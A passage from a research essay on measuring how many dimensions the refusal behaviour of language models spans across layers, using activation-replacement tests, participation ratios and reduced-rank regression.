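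A weaker version, limited to layers after some depth, could be true. Researchers could test it with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts of equal length, like those of Hu and colleagues. At each layer, they would look for a set of $k$ directions that passes two tests on new pairs:

- Replacing only the harmless prompt's components along these directions with those from the harmful prompt, at every token, makes the model refuse.
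- Replacing everything except those components leaves the model willing to answer.

Passing the first test would show that the directions are enough to cause refusal, and passing the second would show that the rest of the activation doesn't provide another way to cause it. Most existing experiments resemble only the first test. The score should come from the first token of the reply, because later reply tokens can attend to the prompt's activations below layer $l$ and so bypass the replacement. The first token is still a rough measure.

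The dimension of refusal at a layer is the smallest $k$ for which some set of $k$ directions passes both tests. If refusal is $k$-dimensional from some depth onward, every later layer should give the same $k$, and the same $k$ directions should pass at all of them. If each layer has a single direction that passes, but no direction passes at every layer, refusal is one-dimensional at each layer and higher-dimensional across them, as in the three-vector example.

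The participation ratio of the directions from all these layers would then show how many dimensions they effectively span. Estimation errors can inflate this ratio, so researchers could estimate the directions separately from each half of the prompts and compare the two sets. Chun and colleagues use a similar correction, combining two noisy measurements of the same quantities so that independent errors cancel on average.

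They also warn against comparing dimension counts based on few samples. The usual estimate of the participation ratio of a set of activations is too low, and the error is worse when the true value is high. By their approximation, with 50 prompts, a layer with a true value of 50 would appear to have about 25, and a layer with a true value of 10 about 8. A fivefold difference between two layers would then look threefold, making dimension seem more constant across depth than it is.

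Reduced-rank regression would take less compute because it requires no interventions. Neuroscientists use it to study how brain areas communicate, predicting the activity of one group of neurons from another through a matrix of limited rank. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes a channel with a rank of 10 whose effective dimension is close to 2, because two dimensions carry most of the predictable activity. Applied to two layers of a language model, the method would estimate how many dimensions of the earlier layer help predict refusal-related activity in the later one.

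The regression would still undercount dimensions in the case that matters most here, where one dimension at an earlier layer becomes three at a later one. A linear prediction of $(s, \text{ReLU}(s-1), \text{ReLU}(s-2))$ from $s$ has rank 1, so the regression would find only one dimension.
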